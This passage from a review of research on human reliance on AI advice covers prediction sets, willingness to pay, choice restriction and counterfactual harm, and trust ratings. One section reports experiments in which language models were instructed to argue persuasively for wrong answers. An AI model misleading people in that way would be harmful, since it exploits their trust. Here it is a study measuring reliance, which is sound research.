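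The median offer, however, was $1.00 for both prediction sets and the top-1 display, and prediction sets raised the average bonus by almost exactly that amount. A typical participant may have valued the display about right, perhaps just by choosing a round number. The average offers were higher because some people made very large ones. In every group, at least one person offered the full $8, although the bonus for the whole task could not exceed $4. Those people may have misunderstood the question or not taken it seriously.

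The mismatch in ranking is weak evidence because the differences in both offers and earnings are uncertain. People offered six cents more for the top-10 display than for the prediction set, with a 95% interval of about −33 to +45 cents. Offers varied so much between people that the researchers would have needed about 4,500 participants per display to reliably detect a true difference of ten cents. In earnings, prediction sets led the top-10 display by ten cents, with a margin of error of about 11 cents if the 2,400 answers with each display were independent.

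That lead also depends on the mix of photographs. If 12 of the 16 had been undistorted and four distorted, the same accuracy rates would have given gains of about $0.90 for the top-10 display and $0.85 for sets, so the top-10 display would have been the most useful as well as the most valued.

Participants also could not easily judge the gain, because they saw their earnings but not what they would have earned without the display. Someone who had made $2.60 would have had to guess that unaided people make about $1.64. Each participant saw only one kind of display, so nobody could compare displays. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they could not observe each person's unaided performance, and recommend that future studies measure performance and perceived value in the same people.

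People can also value a display at more than the bonus it adds. Without one, they had to find a label among 1,000 by typing or searching, and some may have been willing to pay to avoid that effort. Time savings are unlikely to explain the extra value, since people with sets or top-10 lists took slightly longer than people without help.

### Bids that cost money

The offers were hypothetical, because nobody had to pay. Hypothetical answers about AI can be far from what people do, and sometimes they understate how willing people are to use it. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), 33% of answers about a range of tasks expressed a preference for doing them with AI, but when people did the tasks and AI was optional, they used it 47% of the time.

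The usual remedy is a procedure that Becker, DeGroot and Marschak proposed in 1964. It is incentive-compatible, which means that honest answers serve the participant best. In the image task, it could work like this:

1. Each participant receives $4 to spend and states the highest price they would pay for the display.
2. A computer draws a price at random between $0 and $4.
3. If the price is no higher than the bid, the participant pays the price, not the bid, and gets the display for the next 16 photographs.
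4. If the price is higher than the bid, the participant keeps the $4 and works without help.

A person's bid determines only whether they buy the display, not the price they pay, so they do best by bidding exactly what it is worth to them. If the display is worth $1.00 to someone who bids $1.80, and the price is $1.50, they buy it and lose $0.50. If they bid $0.50 and the price is $0.70, they don't buy it and miss a gain of $0.30.

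Even when an experiment rewards honest bids, the bids can be noisy, because a careless bid loses little money on average. If the display is worth v, the bid is b and prices are spread evenly from $0 to R, the expected loss is (b − v)²/(2R). For the person who bids $1.80, this is 0.8²/8, or eight cents.

People also have to understand the procedure. In the version used in *PRISM-X* (2026), people bid for a weekly subscription to an AI assistant and paid the provider's cost if they bid at least that much. They first had to work out what two imaginary bidders would pay. People may also treat a bid as hypothetical even when money is at stake. In *Artificial Aesthetics* (2026), people had $15 to bid for their preferred AI model, but the paper recommends treating the bids as hypothetical or only weakly incentivized.

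*Overvaluing Algorithmic Advice* (Hanaki, Mao and colleagues, 2026) had real payments and a record of unaided performance, both of which the image trial lacked. Participants saw ten charts of past stock prices and forecast each price 30 days ahead. They then bid for advice from an algorithm, professional analysts or students, and forecast the same ten prices again. The computer drew a separate price for the advice on each chart, so people had advice for some charts and not others.

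People still overpaid. They bid most for the algorithm's advice, although it was the least accurate of the three, and they earned less from their improved forecasts than they paid for it. In a second experiment, participants could repeatedly change their bids after detailed feedback on how good the advice was and whether it had paid for itself. They responded mainly to improvements in accuracy, not to the net benefit, and continued to overpay.

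This makes it less likely that people overvalued image displays only because the question was hypothetical. But stock prices are very hard to predict, so almost any bid for a forecast is likely to be too high. The result might be different if the advice were useful.

In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), people seem to have bid too little for an AI tool. The 577 participants watched the tool draw ten diagrams, with one, three or five errors depending on the group. They then bid for the chance to use it, which would earn them $0.50 if it drew the right diagram. If they expected the same error rate when they used it themselves, that chance was worth $0.45, $0.35 or $0.25, but the average bids were $0.27, $0.24 and $0.21.

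Caution, or doubt about writing a good instruction for the tool, may explain part of the shortfall. But bids fell by only six cents while the value fell by 20 cents, so people reacted too little to a large difference in quality.

Economists have found the same pattern with simpler information. Ambuehl and Li (2018), in *Belief updating and the demand for information*, report that people respond too little to increases in the quality of information and so undervalue the best information. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021), participants could buy up to three clues. When one clue justified only 52.5% or 55% certainty, most bought at least one, although it was not worth the price. When a clue justified 73% certainty, 81% bought fewer than the optimal three.

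If people value displays in the same way, they will offer similar amounts even for displays that differ a lot in quality. Willingness to pay would then be a poor guide to which display helps most, even when people are spending real money. The image trial cannot test this because its three displays earned people such similar amounts.

*Hierarchical Conformal Classification* (den Hengst, Blin and colleagues, 2025) tested sets that can replace several similar labels with a broader one, such as "lizard". It recorded only which sets annotators preferred, which is weaker evidence than what people would pay for a set or earn by using it. When annotators had a preference, they favoured these sets over ordinary ones in 57% of text cases and 71% of image cases. As a share of all answers, the figures were 52% and 58%. The annotators were the researchers themselves, who could tell the two kinds of set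 apart, and the study did not test whether the broader labels helped anyone make better decisions.

### What people said they did, and what they chose

Zhang and colleagues also asked participants to describe how they found their answers, then sorted the replies into types. About 81% of those who had a display mentioned consulting it. The table shows three common strategies and one rare one, as a percentage of everyone in each group.

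| Strategy described | Top-1 | Top-10 | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looked at the predictions first, then judged them | 17% | 32% | 39% |
| Formed an idea first, then looked for it in the predictions | 23% | 20% | 23% |
| Used the predictions only when the photograph was too hard | 8% | 25% | 10% |
| Relied only on their own judgment | 3% | 1% | 1% |

The researchers could compare these descriptions with the recorded answers. They counted the people who took all their answers from the display, separately for undistorted and distorted photographs.

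| Display | Took all answers from it, undistorted | Took all answers from it, distorted |
|---|---|---|
| Top-1 | 39% | 3% |
| Top-10 | 95% | 25% |
| Prediction set | 90% | 48% |

The drop between the columns exaggerates the change in behaviour, because each person labelled only four undistorted photographs but 12 distorted ones. Someone whose habits do not change is less likely to take all 12 answers from a display than all four. If everyone in a group had the same chance of choosing from the display on each photograph of the same kind, the figures would imply a chance of about 97% for undistorted photographs and 94% for distorted ones with sets, 99% and 89% with the top-10 display, and 79% and 75% with the top-1 display. These are rough estimates, since people and photographs differ.

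For distorted photographs, people chose from prediction sets at an estimated rate close to the sets' coverage of 95%. The top-10 list contained the right label for only 70% of these photographs, yet people chose from it about 89% of the time, so at least about 19% of their answers came from a list that lacked the right label. People with top-10 lists were more likely than people with sets to choose a label outside the display, but they did so far less often than the right label was missing.

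The descriptions show little sign of this. The top-10 and prediction-set groups reported forming their own idea first about equally often, and almost nobody in either group reported ignoring the predictions. People may accurately report that they check the model's suggestions and still fail to notice when every suggestion is wrong.

The recorded choices cannot show whether people copied an answer from the list or reached it themselves. A quarter of the top-10 group said that they used the predictions only for hard photographs, yet for 95% of the group, the answers to all four undistorted photographs were on the list. Both can be true if people identified the easier animals and objects themselves and their answers were also on the list.

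## Requiring people to choose from the set

In the experiments described so far, people could reject every label in a prediction set and give a different answer. This freedom raises accuracy only if they use it mostly when the right answer is not in the set. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, compared a system that accepted only answers from the set with one that accepted any answer. People were more accurate when they had to choose from the set. However, this restriction prevents people who know the right answer from giving it when it is not in the set.

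### The same photographs with and without a way out

The task used 1,200 ImageNet photographs with added noise, each showing one of 16 things such as a bear, a bicycle or an oven. People working alone labelled 76.0% correctly, and the classifier's top label was right for 84.8%.

The researchers set aside 120 photographs for calibration, then worked out every prediction set that the conformal method could produce for each photograph at any coverage level. This gave 19,200 pairs of a photograph and a set. The participants, 2,751 paid online workers, submitted 194,407 answers, or about ten per pair.

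In the strict version, the question listed only the labels in the set. The lenient version encouraged people to choose from the set but let them pick any other label through an "Other" option. If a set was empty, both versions allowed any answer.

People were more accurate with the strict version at every coverage level that gave competitive results. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez plot accuracy for both versions but do not report the exact numbers. The difference disappeared at very low coverage levels, because many sets were empty and people in both versions were choosing freely.

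### What the departures show about people's judgement

When a set lacks the right label, people who must choose from it are always wrong, so any right answer from people free to choose outside it is a gain. The free group still did worse overall, so it must have lost more right answers on sets that contained the right label than it gained on sets that didn't.

Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez explain the result by comparing two counts from the free group. There were consistently fewer cases where the person was right and the set lacked the true label than cases where the person was wrong and the set contained it. This comparison is weaker evidence than the difference in accuracy, because the second count includes cases where people picked a wrong label from inside the set, a mistake that people in the strict version could also make.

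People can do better when required to choose from the set even if they have some idea of when to leave it. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 sets contain the right label, and a person leaves 90 of those and 50 of the 100 that lack it. This person is five times as likely to leave a set that lacks the right label as one that contains it. If leaving the 50 sets that lack it leads to 30 right answers, but the person would have chosen correctly from 50 of the other 90 sets, being free to leave results in 20 fewer right answers. When few sets lack the right label, people need to be very good at recognizing those sets to benefit from being allowed to leave.

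The study reports no confidence ratings, so it cannot show whether people were less confident when they were wrong to choose an answer outside the set. If they were, a designer could let people choose outside the set only when they are very confident, which might keep most of the 30 gains and avoid many of the 50 losses.

### Accuracy and set size

In the trials by Cresswell and colleagues, larger sets tended to come with harder cases. In the study by Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez, the same photograph appeared with sets of different sizes, which separates the effect of set size from that of difficulty much better. They sorted the photographs into five groups by difficulty and looked only at sets that contained the correct answer. In the three harder groups, people were more accurate with smaller sets. On the easier photographs, they were almost always right regardless of set size.

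Some of this effect is automatic when people have to choose from the set. Even a guess is more likely to be right with fewer labels, and a set containing only the right label guarantees a correct answer. The results are good evidence that shorter sets help people who must choose from them, but weaker evidence about people who can ignore the set.

### How the method searches for the best coverage level

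A designer who restricts people's choices has to balance the wrong choices that people make from long sets against the right answers that short sets leave out. The best coverage level depends on how people choose, so Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez search for it while people use the system.

With 120 calibration photographs, there are only 120 different thresholds to compare. The simplest approach would be to try each one on many photographs. A faster approach relies on the sets being nested, so that lowering the coverage level can only remove labels. For example, a photograph's set might be {bear} at a low level, {bear, dog} at a middle level and {bear, dog, cat} at a high level.

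- If the photograph shows a bear and the person answers "bear", the method assumes that they would also have been right with {bear}.
- If it shows a bear and the person answers "dog", the method assumes that they would also have been wrong with {bear, dog, cat}.
- If it shows a cat, the person is wrong with {bear, dog} and would also have been wrong with {bear}.

Each answer therefore determines the result for about half of the remaining levels, so about seven answers give one result for each of the 120. The method repeats this process and drops a level once the top of the plausible range for its accuracy falls below the bottom of another level's range.

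Regret is the expected number of right answers lost by not using the best level from the start. With m levels and T planned answers, the standard method's regret after t answers grows no faster than √(m t log T). The new method's bound has log m in place of m, so it increases much more slowly as the number of levels grows.

The first two inferences about the bear depend on counterfactual monotonicity, the assumption that a person who picks the right label from a set would also have picked it from any smaller set that still contained it. Nobody can test this directly, because a person who has already seen a photograph with one set cannot judge it afresh with another. A weaker assumption, interventional monotonicity, is only that people are on average at least as likely to be right with the smaller set. The results on set size support the weaker version.

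The search also seems to work despite some violations. For every photograph, the researchers shuffled right and wrong answers among the sets that contained the true label. One form of the search still found a level with accuracy only 3.8% below the best available.

### Counterfactual harm

A restriction causes counterfactual harm when a person who would have been right alone gives a wrong answer because of it. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, developed a way to estimate and limit this harm. The invented example below shows how a system can cause harm and still raise average accuracy.

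| | Images | Right alone | Right with the restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set contains the truth | 90 | 63 | 81 |
| Set lacks the truth | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| All images | 100 | 70 | 81 |

People keep 63 of the 70 answers they would have gotten right alone and gain 18 more when the set contains the correct answer, but they lose the other seven because the set omits it. Accuracy rises from 70% to 81%, and harm is 7%. If the images were of patients, seven people would be misdiagnosed with the system who would have been diagnosed correctly without it.

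Under counterfactual monotonicity, harm is the share of cases where the person is right alone and the set lacks the correct answer. A designer can estimate it from people's unaided answers before anyone uses the system. The weaker assumption gives only a range. In the example, some of the 63 people might have gone wrong with the set while others improved. Because the average cannot fall, each person who went wrong must be offset by one of the 27 who had been wrong alone. At most 27 could therefore have gone wrong, so harm could be anywhere from 7% to 34%. Straitouri and colleagues note that the range is often wide in practice.

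To cap harm, they adapt a method called conformal risk control:

1. Choose the highest acceptable rate of harm, such as 5%.
2. Collect n images with known labels and people's unaided answers.
3. For each possible threshold, count the images where the person was right alone and the set would lack the truth.
4. Add 1 to the count and divide by n + 1. Accept the threshold if the result is no higher than the cap.

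With 99 images and a cap of 5%, a threshold is acceptable only if it leads to harm on at most four images. The guarantee holds on average over cases, as with coverage, so harm could be higher for some groups of people.

Less harm usually means less accuracy. In the invented example, suppose a higher coverage level leaves only four sets without the truth, and people would have been right on their own for three of those images. Harm falls to 3%. But the sets are longer, so people might gain only ten right answers instead of 18, and accuracy would be 67 + 10 = 77%.

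The researchers found this trade-off in the answers of the 2,751 participants and in simulations that used five classifiers and 145 other people's unaided answers. Every system that removed any options caused some harm. A 1% cap on harm ruled out the most accurate systems. Their measure treats all mistakes as equally harmful, so someone designing a system for medicine would also have to decide which diagnoses people must always be able to give.

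### Sets designed for people's accuracy

Even the best coverage level may not give people the best set. Conformal methods normally add labels in order of the model's confidence, regardless of which labels people confuse. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* (De Toni, Okati and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three labels whose true probabilities are 0.40 for A, 0.35 for B and 0.25 for C. When the answer is A, a person guesses at random. When it is B or C, the person is right 60% of the time and says A otherwise. The table shows the result when this person has to choose from each set.

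| Set | Coverage | Person's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| {A} | 40% | 40% |
| {A, B} | 75% | 41% |
| {A, B, C} | 100% | 49% |
| {B, C} | 60% | 60% |

The best set is the fourth, which leaves out A, the most likely label. Without A to distract them, the person always tells B from C. A conformal method that ranks labels by probability could produce any of the first three sets but not this one. The fourth set also causes harm because it prevents the person from choosing A. On their own, they would have correctly chosen A in a third of the cases where it is the answer, or 13% of all cases.

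De Toni and colleagues prove that finding the best set is NP-hard in general, so no known method can do it quickly for long lists of labels. They instead use a shortcut that builds sets one label at a time, always adding the label that gives the highest estimated accuracy, and keeps the best set it finds. The estimate combines the model's probabilities with a record of how often people confuse each pair of labels.

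They tested the method on simulated people who made the same kinds of mistakes that real people had made on the noisy photographs. The third row has the noise level that Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez used.

| Noise | People alone | Classifier | Best conformal sets | Sets built for accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 90.0% | 90.0% | 95.7% | 95.7% |
| Low | 85.9% | 89.5% | 94.6% | 95.1% |
| High | 77.1% | 85.7% | 91.9% | 92.5% |
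| Highest | 60.3% | 79.2% | 86.0% | 87.4% |

Restricting people to any well-chosen set produces most of the improvement over people alone, and the new method adds at most 1.4 points. The study tested the new sets only on simulated people, who chose exactly as the method assumed. Real people may choose differently, so the actual gain may be smaller.

### Letting the person propose answers first

One way to reduce harm is the method by Noorani and colleagues described earlier, which starts from the person's own list of possible answers. *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* describes a one-round version with two limits, one on dropping right labels from the person's list and one on failing to add right labels that the list lacks. It proves that the smallest sets meeting both limits come from using two probability cut-offs, one for keeping the person's labels and one for adding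 new ones. If the limit on dropping right labels is strict, a label that the person proposed can stay even when the model gives it a low probability.

The paper tested this on existing labels for the noisiest photographs. The "human" list held the two labels that several annotators had chosen most often, and it contained the correct label 80% of the time. The combined sets contained it 90% of the time and averaged only 1.49 labels. The model's own sets averaged 1.65 labels at about the same coverage. These figures fit a system that keeps 95% of the correct labels people propose and recovers 70% of those they miss, since 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.70 = 0.90. (The paper's table appears to print the 70% as the permitted failure rate.) Nobody made a decision with the combined sets, so the test did not measure whether people would choose well from them.

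Noorani and colleagues collected live decisions for their multi-round version. Fifty online participants each did 20 trials in which they estimated how many shapes of one kind were in a crowded image. They saw the image for one second and gave a range of three consecutive numbers. An AI model that was given a degraded copy of the image then provided a set. The participants saw the image again for half a second, revised their range, received another set and gave a final range. They were free to ignore either set.

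The system had three versions with different error limits. One could drop the right answer at most 5% of the time and fail to add a missing one at most 50% of the time. With this version, people whose initial range included the right number abandoned it in 5.1% of trials when the system kept it and in 35.3% when the system dropped it. Another version could drop the right answer up to 30% of the time. With that version, people who had initially missed the right number recovered it in 35.8% of trials when the system offered it and in 6.4% when it did not.

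The 35.3% is very uncertain. Each version had about 333 trials, so a 5% limit would allow the model to drop the right answer in about 17 of them, and six out of 17 is 35.3%. The 95% interval would run from about 14% to 62%. The images on which the model dropped the right answer may also have been harder for people.

Even so, the figures show that letting people answer outside the set can both help and hurt. When the system left out people's right answers, about two thirds of them kept those answers anyway, whereas a strict restriction would have forced them all to give them up. But when the set included a right answer that people had missed, about two thirds of them did not adopt it. The study had no group that was required to choose from the set, so it cannot show which effect matters more.

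### When a restriction is justified

Restricting people's choices has also helped in a task that doesn't involve photographs. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025), 1,600 people played a game in which they chose where to put out a spreading wildfire, and an AI system limited which burning squares they could choose. With the best setting, their scores were about 30% better than those of people playing alone and 2.3% better than the AI's. The researchers tried dozens of settings and reported the gain for the best one, so 2.3% is probably a slight overestimate. But people did contribute something, even though the AI was much better at the game than they were.

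In the game and the photograph study, people had no important information that the model lacked. Real experts often have such information, like the doctor with the blood test described earlier, and a strict restriction would stop them from acting on it when it pointed to an answer outside the set.

Private information may matter less often than experts believe. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that statistical models usually match or beat human experts in direct comparisons, contrary to the intuition that private information gives experts an advantage. But these comparisons average over all cases, and a restriction causes harm in the few where the set omits the correct answer. A doctor could be less accurate than the model overall and still be right in many of those cases. The harm estimate accounts for this, provided that the experts have all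 their usual information when they give their unaided answers.

A separate objection concerns responsibility. Noorani and colleagues point out that people, not AI systems, are accountable for decisions and can choose whether to use a system at all. A doctor who has to choose from a set that lacks the right diagnosis would be answerable for a mistake they could not avoid. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez reply that automated systems already stop pilots from taking certain actions. The comparison is imperfect, because those systems are meant to block dangerous actions, while a prediction set with 90% coverage blocks the right answer about one time in ten.

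Requiring people to choose from the set is therefore easiest to defend when mistakes do little harm, people have little information that the machine lacks, and the aim is high average accuracy, as in sorting large numbers of photographs. In medicine, the existing evidence is too weak to justify preventing doctors from choosing an answer outside the set, because the people who did better under restriction were online workers who labelled everyday objects or played a game.

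## Trust ratings compared with what people do with AI advice

The experiments with prediction sets provide little evidence on whether people who report more trust in a model also follow it more. Babbar and colleagues collected trust ratings but published only group averages. Better evidence comes from experiments in which an AI system recommends a single answer. Participants in these experiments never saw a prediction set, so the results do not show how much people trust them. But the questionnaires are similar, and reliance is easier to score because a person's final answer either matches the recommendation or does not.

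### Following an assistant with a bad record

Cameron Jones and co-workers ran four such experiments for *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*. They wrote 30 hard questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, each with two possible answers. One asks whether the water level in a swimming pool goes up or down when someone in a canoe drops a rock into the pool (it goes down). In a preliminary test, 90 students got 47% of the questions right, with an average stated confidence of 64%.

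The first experiment had 123 psychology students and went as follows:

1. Each student answered all 30 questions and rated their confidence in each answer from 0% to 100%.
2. The researchers chose five of these questions for the student to discuss. The first four were the two right answers and the two wrong answers that the student was most confident about. The fifth was one that the student was very unsure about.
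3. The student exchanged text messages about each question with "an advisor" for up to five minutes, then answered again. The advisor was GPT-4.5, a language model from OpenAI, which had instructions to argue for an answer that the researchers had assigned.
4. After each new answer, the student saw the correct one.
5. At the end, the student rated the advisor.

On the first four questions, depending on the student's group, the advisor argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. On the fifth, it always disagreed with the student's initial answer and was right about half the time in every group.

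The researchers counted students as relying on the advisor if they switched to its answer on the fifth question. Unsure students might have switched anyway, so the researchers compared the result with a chance rate of (1 − c)/2, where c is the student's first confidence rating on a scale from 0 to 1. Someone with no confidence would switch half the time, and someone who is certain would never switch. Average confidence on the fifth question was 21%, which gives a chance rate of about 40%. The formula is an assumption, because no group reconsidered the question without advice.

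The table also covers the second and fourth experiments, described below. For "Would follow", which the paper labels "Reliable", students rated how likely they would be to follow the advisor's recommendations in a real situation. For "Often wrong", they rated how often the advisor had said incorrect things. Both scales run from 1 to 7.

| Experiment and advisor's record | Followed on fifth question | "Would follow" | "Often wrong" |
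|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (feedback), always right | 95% | 4.1 | 3.0 |
| 1 (feedback), half right | 80% | 3.9 | 4.6 |
| 1 (feedback), always wrong | 61% | 2.5 | 5.6 |
| 2 (no feedback), always right | 90% | 4.5 | 3.0 |
| 2 (no feedback), half right | 88% | 3.9 | 4.0 |
| 2 (no feedback), always wrong | 89% | 3.9 | 4.0 |
| 4 (feedback), AI, always right | 90% | 5.4 | 2.4 |
| 4 (feedback), AI, half right | 55% | 4.0 | 4.0 |
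| 4 (feedback), human, always right | 51% | 4.3 | 2.8 |
| 4 (feedback), human, half right | 45% | 3.8 | 4.0 |

In the first experiment, students who had just seen the advisor get four questions wrong rated it 2.5 out of 7, yet 61% of them switched to its answer on the fifth, a rate significantly above chance. Based on the sample sizes, this was 22 of 36 students, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 45% to 75%.

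Several details make the gap between the students' ratings and their behaviour less contradictory than it looks. The rating was about a real situation, while the decision was about a puzzle that the student was very unsure of, with no money at stake. The three advisors also ranked in the same order by rating as by how much students relied on them. Low ratings were not limited to the bad advisor, since even the one that was always right scored only 4.1, close to the slider's starting point of 4, although 95% of students followed it.

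Group averages also cannot show that the same students both gave low ratings and followed the advice. If the 14 students who kept their own answers all gave a rating of 1, and the 22 who switched gave about 3.5, the average would still be 2.5. Students' ratings would then match their behaviour quite well.

### What people noticed without feedback

The second experiment repeated the first with 128 new students, who never saw the correct answers. On the fifth question, they followed each of the three advisors 88% to 90% of the time. But they reported that the advisor with the perfect record had been wrong less often than the other two. Their "would follow" ratings were also slightly higher for that advisor, though chance could explain the difference.

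For the third experiment, Jones and colleagues randomly assigned 420 students to receive feedback or not. They dropped the advisor that was right half the time, and replaced the conversation with a one-line hint for some students. The fifth question was now the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence. The advisor always argued for the wrong answer, so every student who followed it made a mistake.

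After conversations with feedback, 67% followed the advisor that had always been right and 21% followed the one that had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that chance could explain. Hints had less influence but showed a similar pattern, with figures of 25% and 6% with feedback and 19% and 16% without it.

The researchers conclude that self-reports mostly tracked reliance, and that where the two differed, the ratings were generally more sensitive to the advisor's quality. The first conclusion fits the table well. The second is less secure because, without feedback, different ratings reflected the advisor's quality in different experiments. In the second experiment, students noticed a difference in how often the advisors were wrong. In the third, they did not, but they rated the bad advisor as less persuasive and more deceptive.

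The comparison is also uneven, because the ratings cover five conversations and the main measure of reliance covers one question. Students' behaviour on the earlier questions depended on the quality of the advice, even without feedback. In the second experiment, when the advisor disagreed with them, they switched to its answer 83% of the time if it was always right and 53% if it was always wrong. They could resist some bad advice on questions they felt sure about, but did not become more cautious on a new question they knew little about. Their final ratings may reflect that earlier resistance.

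The fourth experiment compared AI advisors with human ones. The 263 decision-makers were US adults, and all received feedback. The advisor was either GPT-5 or another participant with the same instructions to persuade. People noticed that human advisors with perfect records made fewer mistakes than those who were right half the time, but they did not follow them significantly more often or rate themselves as significantly more likely to do so. With AI advisors, a perfect record raised both measures.

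The two questions therefore measure different things. People's estimates of how often the advisor was wrong stayed closer to its actual record, while their "would follow" ratings stayed closer to how much they relied on it, with the partial exception of the two better advisors in the first experiment. To learn whether people noticed errors, researchers should ask about errors, since answers to a general question about trust or willingness to follow advice may not show this.

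### What a correlation of 0.425 can predict

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) compared each person's trust in an AI system with their reliance on it. They asked 208 online participants to assess eight claims each, such as the claim that all tea bags contain harmful microplastics. For every claim, the system gave a verdict of true or false and stated its certainty as a percentage. Two of the three groups also saw a written explanation. Everyone could open two documents the system had used as evidence, then chose either to use the system's prediction or to do more research. The system was wrong on four of the eight claims.

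After the last claim, participants rated their agreement with ten statements about the system, which gave a total trust score from 10 to 50. People with higher scores tended to use the system's predictions more often (correlation 0.425). With 208 people, the 95% interval is about 0.31 to 0.53, so the link is very unlikely to be due to chance.

Squaring 0.425 gives 0.18, so trust scores account for 18% of the variance in how often people used the predictions. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, so knowing a person's trust score reduces the typical error in predicting their behaviour by less than 18%. On average, people used the prediction for about 4.4 of the eight claims. Suppose the standard deviation between people was 1.5 claims. Without any information about a participant, the best guess would be 4.4, with a typical error of about 1.5 claims. Knowing the trust score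 would reduce that error to 1.5 × √(1 − 0.18), or about 1.36 claims.

For a participant whose trust score was one standard deviation above average, the best guess would rise to only 5.0 claims, and the plausible range would still run from about two to eight. If both measures follow a bell curve, the more trusting of two randomly chosen people would use the predictions more in about 64% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance.

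Trust scores are more useful for comparing groups. Under the same assumptions, the more trusting half of the participants would use about one more prediction out of eight than the less trusting half. Some of the remaining 82% of the variance reflects noise from observing only eight decisions per person, rather than a flaw in self-report. The correlation might be higher if each person had assessed 80 claims.

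The paper also reports negative correlations between trust and use of the predictions within each of the three groups (−0.35, −0.17 and −0.35). These cannot be right if the overall correlation is +0.425, because the groups had nearly the same average trust and reliance. The three correlations average −0.29, which is the overall correlation the paper gives between trust and use of evidence, so the researchers most likely mislabeled the figures for evidence.

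That correlation of −0.29 means that people who trusted the system more tended to report using the evidence less, although trust accounts for only about 8% of the variance in reported use. Participants reported use by ticking evidence as one of the things they had based a decision on, so both measures are self-reports. The correlation also doesn't show what causes what. Distrust may lead people to check the evidence, and checking may reveal mistakes that reduce trust. One participant wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed", while another found the system less trustworthy when its decision contradicted the evidence.

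### One scale with two names

Sun's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), reports the same experiment as the fact-checking paper, which Sun co-authored, with the same 208 participants and correlations. But in the thesis, Sun calls the trust scale a measure of "subjective reliance".

The new name fits only four of the ten statements, which are about depending on the system, such as feeling comfortable acting on its information. The other six are about whether it is competent, honest and well intended. Someone could agree with all six and still prefer to check every claim.

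The scale's name affects how readers interpret the correlation of 0.425. It means that an attitude partly predicts behaviour if the scale measures trust, but that people are rather poor at describing their own behaviour if it measures subjective reliance. The total score mixes trust and subjective reliance, so it doesn't clearly support either interpretation. Separate correlations for the six statements and the other four would help.

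Researchers also sometimes describe behavior as trust. Jones and colleagues write in their abstract that people learned to "trust" helpful models more, 67% of the time against 21%, but those figures are the shares of students who switched answers. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), a paper on how people scrutinize chatbots in real conversations, cites reviews that warn against a related mistake, treating people's observed dependence on a system as a sign that it is trustworthy.

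### Why ratings and behaviour differ, and how to find out

Whether people follow advice depends on more than how much they trust the advisor. A student with almost no idea of the answer may follow a poor advisor because the alternative is a guess. In the experiments with feedback, the advisor that was always wrong persuaded 61% of students when they were unsure and 21% when they were confident. The chance rates were about 40% and 3%, so most of that difference may come from the students' uncertainty about their own answers. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), an interview and think-aloud study, found that students relied heavily on AI even though they distrusted it for its invented facts and weak mathematics. They trusted human experts more but relied on them less. The study attributes this partly to social barriers to consulting human experts.

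Researchers could test this explanation by randomly varying the payment for a right answer, or how much participants already know, while keeping the advisor and its record the same. If reliance changed but trust ratings did not, something other than trust would have caused the change.

A second possible reason is that one rating covers many decisions. In the fact-checking study, people used the system's prediction 73% of the time when it was right and 36% when it was wrong, a difference that a single score at the end cannot show. Ratings after each claim can capture such differences. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated the usefulness of the system's explanations at 5.3 when it was right and 4.6 when it was wrong. In Babbar and colleagues' calculated averages, by contrast, sets without the right answer scored slightly higher for usefulness. Access to the evidence may have helped people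 in the fact-checking study tell good advice from bad.

A single trust score can also hide opposing judgments. *Trustworthy FinAInce* (2026) compared financial advice written in the style of an online community with advice in the style of an AI system. People rated the community-style advice higher on its message and on safety but lower on the source's knowledge. These differences largely cancelled out in overall trust.

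In an experiment, researchers could ask people to rate their trust in each piece of advice before deciding what to do with it, then give one overall rating at the end. If the separate ratings predicted decisions much better than the overall rating, the poor match between overall trust and decisions would be due to using a single rating. A second group should rate their trust only at the end, because repeated questions about trust may make people more careful.

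The timing of the ratings could produce a gap between stated trust and behaviour even if people report their views accurately. In the first experiment with the wrong advisor, students saw the correct answer to the fifth question before they rated the advisor. The advisor was wrong on about half of those questions, so many students who had just followed it then learned that it was wrong again. Their low ratings may partly reflect what they thought after the decision. Jones and colleagues suggest that students who got no feedback may have judged the advisor by how often they had followed it.

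Researchers could separate these possibilities by randomly assigning people to give the rating before the last question, after answering it, or after seeing the correct answer. An average rating near 2.5 before the last question would rule out hindsight as the main cause of the gap.

Finally, a correlation across people does not show how any one person decides when to use a prediction. Two people can have the same trust score and use the same number of predictions, even if one uses mostly correct predictions and the other mostly wrong ones. Adoption rates for prediction sets have the same limitation.

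In real data, differences between people are easy to confuse with differences between cases. Sun reports that people used the system's prediction in 50% of the decisions for which they had used evidence, and in 64% of the others. Using evidence may have led people to reject predictions, or sceptical people may have both used evidence more often and accepted fewer predictions.

A better design would have each participant rate several advisors of different quality. Researchers could then subtract each person's average rating from each of their ratings, which removes the difference between people who give everything a 6 and people who give everything a 3. If people followed the advisors they rated above their own average, the ratings would help predict their choices, even if the correlation across people was weak. Neither study could test this, because each participant dealt with only one advisor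 or system. The same design would work for prediction sets, with each participant using and rating several models whose sets differed in length and coverage.

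## Confidence in one's own answer, before and after AI advice

Besides trust in the adviser, people's confidence in their own answers might predict whether they take advice. Experiments in which an AI gave a single answer suggest that people take less advice when they feel sure, but that their confidence often only weakly predicts whether they are right.

### Who takes the AI's answer

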